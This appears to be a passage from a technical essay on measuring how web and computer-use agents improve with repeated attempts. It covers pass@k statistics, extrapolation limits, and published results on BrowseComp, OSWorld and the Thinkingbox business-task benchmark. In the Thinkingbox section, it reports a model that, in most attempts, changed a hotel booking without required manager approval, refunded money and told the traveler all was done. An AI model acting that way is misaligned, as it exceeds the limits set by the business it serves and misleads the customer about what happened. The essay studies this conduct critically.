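The theorem does not explain why success rates cluster near zero in this particular way. Schaeffer and colleagues conjecture that benchmark designers deliberately choose problems of varying difficulty, and that researchers are more likely to report striking patterns. If so, an exponent measured on one benchmark may not hold on another, even for the same agent.

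Levi also showed that a different assumption fits the same curves. If all tasks are equally hard but the attempts are not independent, so that each attempt counts for less than the one before, pass@k also rises slowly. This is a realistic concern on live websites, since ten attempts made while a site is down all afternoon are little more informative than one. An evaluator who has only the averaged curve cannot tell which explanation is right. Repeating the attempts on other days would help, because success rates should recover on tasks that failed due to an outage but stay low on tasks that are hard for the agent.

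### Tasks that never succeed

The third column of the table assumes that a fifth of the tasks are impossible, with p exactly zero, and that the success rates of the others still follow Beta(0.5, 0.5). Pass@k then rises toward a ceiling of 80 percent. With each fourfold increase in k, the failure rate falls from 60 percent to 42, 31, 26 and 23 percent, so it no longer halves at each step. Levi's model includes such a ceiling as a factor that multiplies the whole curve.

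A task can be impossible for reasons unrelated to the agent's abilities. The task may be outdated, like the WebVoyager task about a hotel in Bali, or the grader may have the wrong answer on file, or the task may need more steps than the evaluator allows. Singh and Singh (2026), in *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, stress that p is a property of the whole test procedure, so changing the prompt, the step limit or the scoring program can change p. A plateau at 80 percent is therefore specific to that procedure, and a higher step limit might raise it.

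A language model that samples from its full vocabulary gives every answer some probability, however small, so in principle the model itself rarely makes p exactly zero. A measured plateau may therefore include tasks that the model can solve, but so rarely that nobody has run enough attempts to see a success.

### How little a few attempts can settle

Suppose an agent fails all n attempts at a task. Its success rate per attempt, p, may be zero, but it may also be as high as about 3/n, because an agent with that rate would still have a 5 percent chance of failing n times in a row. After 100 failures, p could plausibly be as high as 3 percent, and at that rate another 100 attempts would have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one success.

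This makes a plateau hard to distinguish from a slow power law. For example, the benchmark on which a fifth of tasks are impossible has nearly the same early pass@k curve as one on which p follows Beta(0.24, 0.35) and no task is impossible. The curves stay less than one percentage point apart over the first 16 attempts. At k = 1,000, the benchmark with impossible tasks has reached 79 percent and is nearly at its ceiling, while the other has reached 89 percent and will eventually approach 100. On a test of 100 tasks, the chance error in pass@16 is between 4 and 5 percentage points, which is far too large to tell which kind of benchmark it is.

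More tasks would separate these two curves, but Singh and Singh prove that for some other pairs no number of tasks is enough. With n attempts per task, an evaluator learns how many tasks had zero successes, how many had one, and so on up to n. These frequencies determine pass@k for every k up to n. For any larger k, there are two distributions of p that produce the same frequencies but different values of pass@k.

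A small version of their construction uses three attempts per task, the number that developers of web agents often choose. On benchmark X, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On benchmark Y, half the tasks have a success rate of 0.211 and the other half 0.789. On both, a quarter of the tasks will have zero successes in three attempts, a quarter one, a quarter two and a quarter three, so pass@3 is 75 percent. But pass@10 is 91 percent on X and 95 percent on Y, and after 100 attempts 1 percent of the tasks on X remain unsolved and practically none on Y. As attempts increase, the share of unsolved tasks falls as a power law on X and exponentially on Y. Testing a few hundred tasks ten times each might reveal this difference, but testing a million tasks three times each would not.

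With three attempts per task, adding more tasks generally makes the estimate of pass@3 more precise but doesn't determine pass@k for larger k. There are exceptions, because some sets of frequencies fit only one distribution of p. For example, if the number of tasks is unlimited and every task succeeds on all three attempts, p must be 1 for every task.

Singh and Singh also give a rule for bounding pass@k using only the share of failed tasks. If a share q of tasks has no success in n attempts, then the share with no success in a larger number of attempts, k, lies between q^(k/n) and q. The Alibaba agent failed all three attempts on about 40 percent of the BrowseComp questions. From that figure alone, and ignoring chance error, its pass@30 could be anywhere from 60 percent, if all the failed questions are impossible for it, to 99.99 percent, if all the questions are equally hard.

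The full frequencies narrow the range, but sometimes not by much. Singh and Singh took the records of Brown and colleagues, which contain 10,000 attempts per problem, and calculated what an evaluator would have known after only 16. For the larger of two Llama 3 models on the MATH problems, the true failure rate at k = 1,000 was about 3.1 percent. The results of 16 attempts per problem were compatible with any rate from 0.003 to 7.6 percent. On CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the range was 50 to 78 percent. These ranges already assume an unlimited number of problems with the same mix of difficulty. With 64 attempts per problem, the larger model's range on MATH shrank to between 3.1 and 3.2 percent.

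Even 10,000 attempts leave some doubt about the plateau. On CodeContests, the larger Llama model failed all 10,000 attempts on 87 of the 140 problems. For any one of them, p could still be as high as 0.03 percent. Most are unlikely to have a p that high, because about 95 percent of problems with that success rate would have been solved at least once. Singh and Singh found that 71 percent of all the problems remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts if p is zero for these 87, and 68 percent if each gets a small positive p, as a common statistical convention recommends.

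### Predicting pass@k at large k

Researchers want to estimate pass@1000 without running 1,000 attempts at every task. One common method is to plot the measured part of the curve on logarithmic axes, where a power law becomes a straight line, and extend the line. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) list several faults in this method. The line-fitting procedure assumes that the points on the curve are independent measurements, but they all come from the same attempts. Some points are also more precise than others. The most serious fault is that the slope at small k may differ from the slope at large k.

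Their example is a failure curve with two parts:

1 − pass@k = A·k^(−α) + B·k^(−β)

where A is much larger than B, but α is also larger than β. The first part dominates at small k and then dies away, leaving the second. With A = 0.9, α = 1, B = 0.02 and β = 0.2, failures fall from 92 percent at one attempt to 10 percent at ten. A straight line through those two points predicts failures of 0.014 percent at k = 10,000. The actual figure is 0.33 percent, more than twenty times as high. A small group of very hard tasks, almost invisible in the first ten attempts, accounts for nearly all of the difference.

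Kazdan and colleagues instead estimate the distribution of p. They assume a beta distribution, find the two parameters that make the observed numbers of successes most likely, and calculate pass@k from them. Schaeffer and colleagues had already used a related method, which estimated the exponent on simulated data with about a tenth of the error of the straight-line method. But Kazdan and colleagues found that the way it sorted success rates into bins made tasks look harder than they were, so their version doesn't use bins. With a budget of 10,000 attempts for a whole benchmark, their method's predictions were far closer than those of the older methods to the values measured from 10,000 attempts at each problem.

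They also changed which tasks receive the attempts. Finding out whether an easy task has a success rate of 25 or 75 percent adds little to an estimate of pass@1000, since the agent will solve it either way. For a simple estimator, they calculated that attempts are most valuable on tasks with a success rate near 1/(2k), or 0.05 percent when k is 1,000. Since nobody knows the success rates beforehand, their procedure keeps giving the next attempt to the task that looks hardest so far. In simulations, this helped greatly when a benchmark had many easy tasks and one very hard one. On real data, they had trouble separating its benefit from that of the better statistical model.

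All these predictions depend on the assumed shape of the distribution near zero, where a small sample gives the least information. Singh and Singh tested the beta method on four combinations of model and benchmark, with 64 attempts per problem. In three of them, it overestimated failures at k = 1,000 by 6 to 43 percent. In the fourth, which used school mathematics problems, it predicted a failure rate of 0.001 percent when the best estimate was 0.21 percent. The larger Llama model solved 126 of the 127 problems more than 20 percent of the time and the remaining one only 13 times in 10,000, a single outlier that no beta distribution can reproduce.

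Singh and Singh accept that such forecasts can be useful when they have a record of predicting held-out results. They advise reporting three things separately: the pass@k measured directly from the attempts, the range of larger-k values compatible with the data, and any forecast that depends on an assumed distribution. For a web agent with three attempts per task, only pass@1, pass@2 and pass@3 can be measured directly. The agent curves in the next section therefore stop at the number of attempts actually run.

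### The cost of each newly solved task

The slow rise of pass@k also makes each additional solved task more expensive than the last. If p follows a beta distribution with parameters α and β, and a task has already failed n times, Meir and colleagues show that the next attempt succeeds with probability

α / (α + β + n)

If success rates across tasks follow a Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, the chance that the next attempt at a task succeeds is 50 percent at first, 5 percent after nine failures and 0.5 percent after 99. This chance falls even though the agent has not become worse, because most of the easy tasks have already been solved and those left are mostly hard. An operator who retries only the unsolved tasks therefore needs an average of 2 attempts per newly solved task in the first round, 20 in the tenth and 200 in the hundredth.

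The order of the attempts strongly affects how many tasks get solved. If an operator works on each task until it succeeds before starting the next, the average number of attempts needed per task is infinite when b is 1 or less, because the few tasks with p near zero take so many attempts. Meir and colleagues prove that under this policy, when b is below 1, the number of solved tasks grows only as t^b, where t is the total number of attempts. With b = 0.5, doubling the number of attempts yields about 41 percent more solved tasks, even if the supply of new tasks is unlimited.

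Meir and colleagues' alternative, Reset and Discard, gives every task one attempt, removes the tasks that succeeded, and then gives every remaining task another. A failure is evidence that a task is hard, so the next attempt is more likely to succeed on a fresh task. They prove that when the difficulty of the tasks is unknown in advance, no other way of allocating independent attempts solves more tasks on average for the same budget.

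For 100 tasks with p drawn from Beta(0.5, 0.5), the expected results are as follows.

| Rounds | Tasks solved | Total attempts | Attempts per additional task since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 100 | 2 |
| 4 | 73 | 219 | 5 |
| 16 | 86 | 448 | 17 |
| 64 | 93 | 901 | 65 |

Running all 16 attempts on every task, even after a success, would take 1,600 attempts and solve the same 86 tasks. Measuring pass@16 in the standard way requires all 1,600, but an operator who only wants the tasks done can stop each one after its first success.

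Meir and colleagues tested Reset and Discard on recorded attempts at several benchmarks. On SWE-bench Lite, where each attempt is a full run of a coding agent on a real software problem, the method solved the same number of problems with 17 to 36 times fewer attempts than the policy of finishing each task before starting the next. That policy is easy to beat because a single impossible task can use up the entire remaining budget. An operator who already limits the number of attempts per task should expect a smaller saving.

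Reset and Discard does not raise the plateau, and the last few tasks still take many attempts. It also needs a way to recognize success, because it discards tasks once they are solved. Meir and colleagues prove that the method keeps its advantage with an imperfect checker, as long as the checker's false positive and false negative rates add up to less than 1. Software tests easily meet that condition, but an operator may have no way to check a web agent's answer to an obscure question.

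## How far success has risen with more attempts

Few developers have published pass@k results for web agents, and most of those results stop at three to ten attempts. Of the results covered here, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) allowed the most attempts on the live web, giving Alibaba's research agent AgentFounder up to 18 per BrowseComp question. Gupta, Wolters and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoWeb*, measured pass@4 for a small open agent that works from screenshots of live websites. Andreux, Bakler and colleagues (2025), in *Surfer 2*, tested one agent on live sites and on copies of sites, with up to ten attempts per task. The most extensive results for a resettable environment come from Thinkingbox, a Microsoft benchmark of 507 business-support tasks. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran 18 models on it, 20 times per task.

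The table lists these results and those of Tongyi DeepResearch, the Alibaba agent from the earlier sections. The "equally hard" column gives the pass@k each agent would have if its success rate were the same on every task, calculated as 1 − (1 − pass@1)^k. The curves cover different numbers of attempts, so the last column gives the average reduction in failures each time the number of attempts doubles.

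| Agent | Tasks | Environment | k | Pass@1 | Pass@k | Pass@k if equally hard | Failures cut per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | BrowseComp | Live | 3 | 43.4% | 59.6% | 82% | 19% |
| AgentFounder | BrowseComp | Live | 16 | 31.5% | 75.8% | 99.8% | 23% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | WebVoyager | Live | 4 | 78.2% | 94.7% | 99.8% | 51% |
| MolmoWeb-8B | Online-Mind2Web | Live | 4 | 35.3% | 60.5% | 82% | 22% |
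| Surfer 2 | WebVoyager | Live | 10 | 97.1% | 100% | almost 100% | no failures left |
| Surfer 2 | WebArena | Resettable | 10 | 69.6% | 84.9% | almost 100% | 19% |
| Surfer 2 | OSWorld | Resettable | 10 | 60.1% | 77.0% | 99.99% | 15% |
| Surfer 2 | AndroidWorld | Resettable | 3 | 87.1% | 93.1% | 99.8% | 33% |
| Kimi-K3 | Thinkingbox | Resettable | 20 | 57.4% | 93.9% | almost 100% | 36% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Thinkingbox | Resettable | 20 | 58.3% | 71.0% | almost 100% | 8% |

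Every agent solved more tasks with more attempts. All except Surfer 2 on WebVoyager still fell short of the equal-difficulty figure, usually by a wide margin, because they failed some tasks repeatedly.

Results from live and resettable environments overlap. Kimi-K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cut its failures by 36 percent with each doubling of attempts in an environment that starts out identical each time. That is a faster drop than either Alibaba agent achieved on the live web. Success can therefore rise steeply with more attempts even without an unstable web. The table doesn't show how much instability adds, because no agent in it attempted the same tasks in both kinds of environment.

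### Live websites

Tongyi DeepResearch answered correctly in 43.4 percent of its attempts at BrowseComp questions, and it answered 59.64 percent of the questions correctly at least once in three attempts. It failed all three attempts on about 40 percent of the questions, compared with the 18 percent expected if all the questions had been equally hard for it.

The two published figures also limit how consistent the agent can have been. Let a₁, a₂ and a₃ be the shares of questions with one, two and three correct answers. Then

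a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0.596

a₁ + 2a₂ + 3a₃ = 3 × 0.434 = 1.302

Subtracting twice the first equation from the second gives a₃ − a₁ = 0.109, so the agent answered at least 11 percent of the questions correctly all three times. The figure could be as high as 35 percent if no question had exactly two correct answers. An agent that succeeds all three times on 35 percent of the questions is much more useful than one that does so on 11 percent, but both would have produced the same published scores.

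The pattern was similar on two other tests. On BrowseComp-ZH, a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, the score rose from 46.7 to 63.67 percent, but it would have reached 85 percent if all questions were equally difficult. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, the score rose from 32.9 to 45.9 percent, compared with 70 percent under the same assumption.

The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* takes the pass@3 scores as evidence of the agent's "strong potential". The scores show that the agent could find the answer to a further 16 percent of the BrowseComp questions, beyond its average, if it had three attempts and someone could tell which answer was right. The team's Heavy Mode, which merges the findings of several parallel runs, is one way to use extra attempts. But the agent did not find the answer to 40 percent of the questions in any of its three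 attempts.

AgentFounder's curve goes further, with failures on BrowseComp falling from 68.5 percent with one attempt per question to 24.2 percent with 16. If all questions were equally difficult, failures would have dropped below 1 percent by the 13th attempt. Su and colleagues describe the gain of only 1.16 percentage points from 16 to 18 attempts as "gradual saturation", but this is weak evidence of a plateau because two attempts are a small addition to 16. A power law drawn through the results at 1 and 16 attempts, with an exponent of about 0.38, predicts a gain of 1.0 points over the same range. The measured gain was slightly larger, so success was still rising about as fast as a power law would predict.

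The curve starts at 31.5 percent, below the 39.9 percent the agent scores on BrowseComp in the paper's main results. The difference may be due to the sampling temperature, which Su and colleagues raised for this test to make the attempts more varied. Measured from the main result, the gain from 16 attempts is 36 percentage points instead of 44. The settings behind the 39.9 percent score are the better choice for someone who plans to run the agent only once.

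A version of AgentFounder also made three attempts at each of 103 text-only GAIA questions. Its score rose from 72.8 percent with one attempt to 82.5 percent with three. If all the questions had been equally difficult, it would have reached 98 percent. The score rose from 79.5 to 87.2 percent on the easiest questions and from 50.0 to 58.3 percent on the hardest. The two gains were about the same even though the hardest level had far more room to improve, but that level contains few questions.

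MolmoWeb-8B, from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the steepest measured rise on the live web. Gupta and colleagues ran it five times on each task and used the unbiased estimator to calculate pass@k up to k = 4. On WebVoyager, its success rate rose from 78.2 percent with one attempt to 94.7 percent with four. On Online-Mind2Web, another set of tasks on live websites, it reached only 60.5 percent with four attempts. How much an agent gains from more attempts can vary between tests, depending on how many of the tasks are nearly impossible for it.

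Gupta and colleagues reduced the web's instability by updating the dates in old tasks, running the browsers on a service that can solve some CAPTCHAs, and allowing up to ten retries when the environment failed. These retries did not count as new attempts, so an agent that lost its browser three times and then finished the task had used only one of its four attempts. Counting every crash as a failed attempt would have produced a lower pass@1 and a larger rise over four attempts.

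In the same study, three attempts of at most 30 steps each solved 86.2 percent of the WebVoyager tasks, while a single attempt of up to 100 steps solved 78.2 percent. Retrying looks like the better use of about the same number of steps, perhaps because a fresh start lets the agent escape an early mistake. But the comparison favors the short attempts, because a model judge picked the best of the three and the same kind of judge decided whether the task counted as solved.

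H Company's Surfer 2 solved 97.1 percent of 590 WebVoyager tasks in one attempt and all of them within ten. The tasks came from a curated list that excludes outdated ones. The team also rotated the agent's IP addresses to avoid blocks and moved Google searches to Bing. A pass@1 this high leaves almost no room for more attempts to raise the success rate. If all tasks were equally difficult, pass@2 would already be 99.9 percent.

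Grading errors could also explain why some of the last few tasks passed. The team graded attempts by a majority vote of three calls to GPT-4o, and Andreux and colleagues put the error rate of evaluation by language models at 5 to 10 percent. If a grader wrongly accepted 5 percent of failed attempts, independently each time, a task that the agent always failed would have a 40 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. At 10 percent, the chance would be 65 percent. The stated error rate also includes successes that were wrongly rejected, so the rate of wrong acceptances may be lower. Even so, a perfect pass@10 does not prove that the agent can do all 590 tasks.

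Of these live-web curves, only AgentFounder's goes beyond ten attempts. The others probably stop at ten or fewer partly because of cost. Andreux and colleagues report that the planning part of their agent alone can cost $1 to $5 on a complex task. At those prices, ten attempts at each of 590 tasks, or 5,900 runs, would cost about $6,000 to $30,000. Time is another obstacle, because websites are more likely to change during a long series of attempts.

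### Copies of websites and simulated computers

Surfer 2 has more room for improvement in resettable environments. On WebArena's replica websites, ten attempts raised its score from 69.6 to 84.9 percent. On OSWorld's desktop tasks, it scored 60.1 percent with one attempt, 72.0 percent with five and 77.0 percent with ten. On AndroidWorld, a set of 116 tasks on a simulated phone, it scored 87.1 percent with one attempt, 90.5 percent with two and 93.1 percent with three, leaving 15, 11 and 8 tasks unsolved.

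Andreux and colleagues write that extra attempts on WebArena mainly widen the range of tasks the agent can complete, "rather than increasing single-run reliability". They also argue that most of the remaining failures come from "local exploration traps", wrong turns that another attempt might avoid, and not from systematic errors in reasoning.

The figures only partly support this second claim. On WebArena, a single attempt would miss 30.4 percent of tasks, and extra attempts solved about half of these (15.3 percentage points). On OSWorld, they solved 42 percent of the missed tasks. On AndroidWorld, where Andreux and colleagues similarly attribute most errors to chance in perception or planning, the share was 47 percent after three attempts. The remaining tasks went unsolved in every attempt, though more attempts would presumably have solved more of them.

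The paper also states that Surfer 2 exceeds human performance on all the benchmarks when given multiple attempts. On OSWorld, it compares the agent's best of ten attempts with a human success rate of 72.4 percent. The fair comparison is with the agent's ordinary success rate of 60.1 percent, because people would also do better if only the best of ten attempts counted.

Newer models have since exceeded Surfer 2's ten-attempt score in a single attempt. *CUA-Speedrun* (Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2026) lists recent models with reported scores of 78.7 to 86.1 percent on OSWorld-Verified, a revised version of the benchmark, so the comparison is inexact. The result weakly supports the idea that pass@10 can indicate what later agents will do reliably, because the newer models are different systems and may be succeeding on different tasks from those Surfer 2 solved occasionally.

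### Twenty attempts at 507 business tasks

Thinkingbox shows in much more detail how agents' results vary across repeated attempts, because Li and colleagues published how many tasks each model never passed, sometimes passed and always passed. The tasks come from five fictional organizations, including a retailer, a hotel chain and an insurer. The setup resembles that of τ-bench, with a simulated customer or employee and a program that checks the final database. An attempt fails if the agent misses a required change or makes an extra one. For 30 of the tasks, a model also checks the agent's last message.

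The following table shows how five of the models did over 20 attempts at each task.

| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@20 | Tasks never passed | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 106 | 160 | 241 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 45 | 334 | 128 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 147 | 129 | 231 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 31 | 408 | 68 |
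| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 54 | 415 | 38 |

Kimi-K3 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have nearly the same pass@1, with a difference well within the margin of error. Otherwise, Astra resembles the imaginary agent B from the earlier section on pass^k, and Kimi-K3 resembles agent A. Astra had the same result in all 20 attempts on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 had mixed results on four fifths of them. Kimi-K3 therefore solved 116 more tasks at least once, and Astra solved 163 more in every attempt.

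As with those two agents, the choice depends on whether someone can check the results. Astra is better for handling refunds unattended, and Kimi-K3 is better for work where a company can discard bad results before they take effect.

Most of the tasks that Astra never passed were possible. Astra failed 147 tasks in all 20 attempts and Kimi-K3 failed only 31, so Kimi-K3 passed at least 116 of Astra's 147 at least once. Broken tasks or wrong answers in the grader could therefore explain at most a small part of Astra's plateau. More likely, Astra made much the same mistake each time, such as misreading a company policy, while Kimi-K3's attempts varied enough to succeed occasionally. Astra may also pass some of these tasks too rarely for a success to show up in 20 attempts.

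In one benchmark case from Microsoft's post *ThinkingBox* (2026), a traveler wants to exchange the suite in a $1,450 hotel booking for a deluxe room, but company policy requires a manager's approval first. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B changed the room without approval, refunded money and told the traveler that everything was done. Pass@20 would still count the task as solved if any of the other five attempts were correct. A real hotel would have to recover the refund, whereas the test database resets after each mistake.

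The published pass^20 figures need correcting before anyone compares them. Kimi-K3 passed 68 of 507 tasks, or 13.4 percent, on all 20 attempts, but Li and colleagues report 17.60 percent. Their paper uses the plug-in estimate, which raises each task's observed success rate to the 20th power and averages the results. A task with 19 successes in 20 attempts counts as 0.95^20, or 0.36, of a passed task, even though the agent failed it once.

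Li and colleagues chose this estimate because the unbiased one is zero for any task with fewer than 20 successes, so it cannot distinguish between models on difficult tasks. They acknowledge that their estimate is biased. The bias is largest for agents with many near-perfect records. It adds 4.2 percentage points for Kimi-K3 but only 1.3 for Astra, raising Astra's estimate from 45.6 to 46.9 percent.

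Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic, appears to be an exception. Its published pass^20 of 47.53 percent is exactly the share of tasks it passed every time (241 of 507). The plug-in estimate would be higher unless the 160 tasks it passed only sometimes added almost nothing, which is unlikely. The paper may therefore have used a different formula for this model. It is safer to compare the shares of tasks passed every time, which are 47.5 percent for Opus 5 and 45.6 percent for Astra.

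As on τ-bench, even the corrected figures are far higher than they would be if all tasks were equally difficult. An agent with a 57 percent chance of passing each attempt would pass all 20 on only about one task in 70,000, but Kimi-K3 did so on 68 of 507.

Accuracy and reliability did not always improve together from one model to the next on this benchmark. GPT-5.4 scored seven percentage points higher than the newer GPT-6 Astra on pass@1, but it passed 128 tasks every time, compared with Astra's 231. Reporting only pass@1 would have missed this gain in reliability, which was the largest change between the two OpenAI models. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 5, both measures rose, pass@1 from 32.1 to 66.5 percent and the number of tasks passed every time from 70 to 241.

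### What a stable average shows

The Alibaba team also says its three runs demonstrate robustness, because their average score was close to the best one despite the "unstable evaluation environment". On a large benchmark, however, the two scores would be close even if the agent answered a different set of questions correctly in each run.

On a fixed set of M tasks, only the part of the earlier variance formula that comes from the attempts applies. With one attempt at each task, it is

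variance = (average of p(1 − p)) / M

On a benchmark as large as BrowseComp, which has 1,266 questions, it is hard to tell from an agent's average score and best run whether it answers the same questions correctly each time. An agent with a 43.4 percent chance of answering each question correctly would be unpredictable on any one of them, but its luck would mostly cancel out over the whole benchmark. Its score would vary between runs with a standard deviation of only 1.4 percentage points, and the best of three runs would typically beat their average by about 1.2 points. If an agent always answered the same questions correctly, its best run would equal its average.

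The team's result shows that the evaluation was robust in the sense that no run went badly wrong, for example because the search service was down for hours. To show that the agent was consistent, the team would need to report the share of questions the agent answered correctly in all three runs. Based on the published averages, that share could be anywhere from 11 to 35 percent.

On a smaller benchmark, the variation between runs is more informative. For a single task, pass@2 is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p + p(1 − p). Averaged over all the tasks, this means that

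pass@2 − pass@1 = average of p(1 − p) = M × variance

A reader who knows only the spread of the average scores can therefore estimate how much a second attempt would help, if luck on one task is independent of luck on another.

Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 OSWorld tasks chosen to represent the full benchmark. At its low reasoning setting, the model scored an average of 90.8 percent, plus or minus 1.8 points. If 1.8 points is the standard deviation between runs, which is what the paper's error bars show for task times, the formula implies that a second attempt would add 50 × 0.018², or about 1.6 percentage points. If all the tasks were equally hard, a second attempt would add 8.4 points, and the standard deviation between runs would be about 4.1 points.

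This suggests a nearly flat pass@k curve, but the evidence is limited. Five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, and an agent equally likely to succeed on every task would show this little variation about 6 percent of the time. The scores also include partial credit for unfinished tasks, which reduces the variation. Because the average is already above 90 percent, more attempts could add at most 9 points.

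The same calculation gives a rough estimate for WebArena. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5-mini three times on all 812 tasks, and it scored 54.8 percent on average. On the 180 tasks that involve the software platform GitLab, the best and worst runs differed by 4.4 percentage points, or eight tasks. The variation between runs in all six of WebArena's domains together implies that a second attempt would add about 6 points, bringing pass@2 to 61 percent. If every task were equally difficult for the agent, pass@2 would be 80 percent. Because the estimate is based on only three runs, the true gain could easily be half or three times as large.

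That paper mainly studies agents that write notes after each task and consult them on later ones. Their repeated runs are not independent attempts at each task, because an early success or failure changes the notes and so affects later tasks. In 17 of 24 comparisons, adding this kind of memory increased the variation between runs. On the GitLab tasks, one memory method widened the gap between the best and worst runs from 4.4 to 7.8 points. The paper therefore reports the spread of whole runs and notes that pass@3 and pass^3 do not directly apply. The formula for pass@2 does not apply to these agents either, because it would treat differences caused by the notes as chance variation on separate tasks.

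On both Thinkingbox and OSWorld, GPT-6 Astra seems to get the same result most of the time when it repeats a task. It nearly always succeeded on the OSWorld tasks, which are mostly short and took it about six rounds of actions on average. On Thinkingbox, where it had to follow long policy documents and leave the records in exactly the right state, it failed all 20 attempts at 29 percent of the tasks. An operator could probably rely on it for work like the OSWorld tasks. For work like the Thinkingbox tasks, the operator would first have to find out which jobs it always gets wrong, and retrying those jobs would rarely help.

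## What differs between attempts: the agent or the web

If one attempt fails and the next succeeds, something must have differed between them. The agent may have made different choices, or the websites may have responded differently, and the pass@k curve alone rarely shows which.

Suppose an agent never makes a mistake, but the website it needs works on only 70 percent of attempts. Another agent uses a website that always works, but makes a mistake on 30 percent of its attempts. Both have a pass@1 of 70 percent, a pass@2 of 91 percent and a pass@3 of 97.3 percent. If the first agent takes a test in which the websites for 30 percent of the tasks are down throughout, it solves 70 percent of the tasks, however many attempts it makes.

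| Test | Pass@1 | Pass@2 | Pass@3 | Pass@1 if every website worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless agent, website works on 70% of attempts | 70% | 91% | 97.3% | 100% |
| Agent errs on 30% of attempts, website always works | 70% | 91% | 97.3% | 70% |
| Faultless agent, websites down throughout for 30% of tasks | 70% | 70% | 70% | 100% |

The unreliable website and the unreliable agent both produce a rising curve, so a rising curve does not show that the web is unstable. A flat curve is just as hard to interpret. The long outage produces the same kind of results as agent B from the earlier sections, which always succeeds on some tasks and never on the others, even though the agent in the outage case could do every task. A company that wants to use an agent on its own stable software needs the figure in the last column, which cannot be read from the curve.

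Most real tests mix these situations. Let s be the probability that the agent succeeds given the state of the web during the attempt, meaning which pages load, what the search engine returns and so on. The single-attempt success rate p is the average of s over all the states the agent might meet. The variance of a single result then splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = average of s(1 − s) + variance of s

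If s is the agent's chance of success given the state of the web, and p is the average of s, the variance in the outcome of an attempt has two parts. The average of s(1 − s) is the variance that would remain if the web stayed the same between attempts, and the variance of s comes from changes in the web. For example, if a website works on 80 percent of days and the agent succeeds on 75 percent of its attempts when the website works, p is 0.6. The total variance is 0.24, of which 0.15 comes from the agent and 0.09 from the web.

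### The temperature test

Wu and colleagues attribute much of the variation in WebDancer's results to changes in the web. They ran the agent on GAIA at several temperatures, found that pass@1 and pass@3 hardly changed, and concluded that "decoding variability alone does not account for agent instability".

The pass@1 result has little bearing on why attempts differ, because an average can stay the same while individual attempts vary a great deal. The pass@3 result is more relevant because, if random word choice were the main cause, a low temperature should make attempts more alike and bring pass@3 down toward pass@1. This assumes that an agent repeats itself at a low temperature, but experiments without live websites show that it often does not.

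In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. In each task, an agent repairs a real program and unit tests check the repair. They combined three models with two scaffolds (the software that runs a model in a loop and gives it tools) and tested each combination at its usual temperature and at zero. Setting the temperature to zero never reduced the variation between runs, and sometimes increased it.

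Devstral-2's average, like WebDancer's, barely changed with temperature. With the simpler scaffold, it solved 63.5 percent of the tasks at a temperature of 0.2 and 63.8 percent at zero. By Wu and colleagues' reasoning, its remaining variation should come from the environment. But these tasks involved no live websites, and the standard deviation between runs was still 1.1 percentage points at 0.2 and 1.6 at zero. Another model, DeepSWE-preview, fell from 31.4 to 20.4 percent when the temperature was lowered to zero, while its standard deviation stayed at 1.0. Whether a model's average changes with temperature is therefore a poor guide to the variation between its attempts.

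A gap between pass@1 and pass@k at temperature zero is not evidence of an unstable web either. The largest gain from retrying in the experiment came at temperature zero, where Devstral-2 with the other scaffold went from 35.4 percent on one attempt to about 60 percent on five.

A model can produce different text from the same input even at temperature zero, which in theory makes its output deterministic. The computed probabilities vary slightly because computers round the result of each addition, so the total depends on the order of the additions. That order can change with the hardware and with the other requests the server is processing. When two words are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the model then continues from a different text.

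Bjarnason and colleagues give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to change how Django splits long lists into pages. Two runs of the model Qwen3-32B at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens, or word fragments. One run then generated a plan to search for the relevant piece of code and looked in a single file, while the other generated a plan to check the source code and searched a whole directory. The run that searched one file made a change in the wrong place and broke the program. The other run read more of the code and solved the task. For DeepSWE-preview, two runs first differed at a median of the 5th token at its usual temperature and the 56th at temperature zero, which is still very early in an attempt.

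WebDancer's test was also small. Its GAIA percentages correspond to 103 questions, few enough that chance can move a score by several points, so a modest effect of temperature could have gone unnoticed.

Wu and colleagues offer another experiment as evidence that web agents are hard to stabilize. They trained a small model for ten rounds on 69 successful attempts at GAIA questions, then tested it on the same set at temperature zero. It answered only 37.4 percent correctly. A changed web could explain this, because memorized searches and clicks no longer work when the results differ. But the small model may also have memorized the attempts poorly, or failed to recover after a single unfamiliar page. If it were tested again with the stored search results and pages from the original attempts, and succeeded on questions it had failed on the live web, the changed web would be the likely cause.

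### How to isolate the web

An evaluator can apply the same idea to a whole benchmark by running one agent several times on live websites and several times on frozen copies, with the same tasks, step limit and grader. Differences between attempts on the frozen copies come from the agent, so the extra variation on the live sites comes from the web. A frozen copy captures the web at only one moment, so the experiment needs copies from several days, including days when the sites worked poorly.

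Some of the materials for comparing a frozen web with the live one already exist. An agent could attempt the BrowseComp-Plus questions both with their fixed collection of documents and on the live web. But the search tools would differ, which could change the agent's average score as well as its consistency. For tasks that involve clicking and filling in forms, the rebuilt websites from *WebAnything* could serve as the frozen version if they are close enough to the originals.

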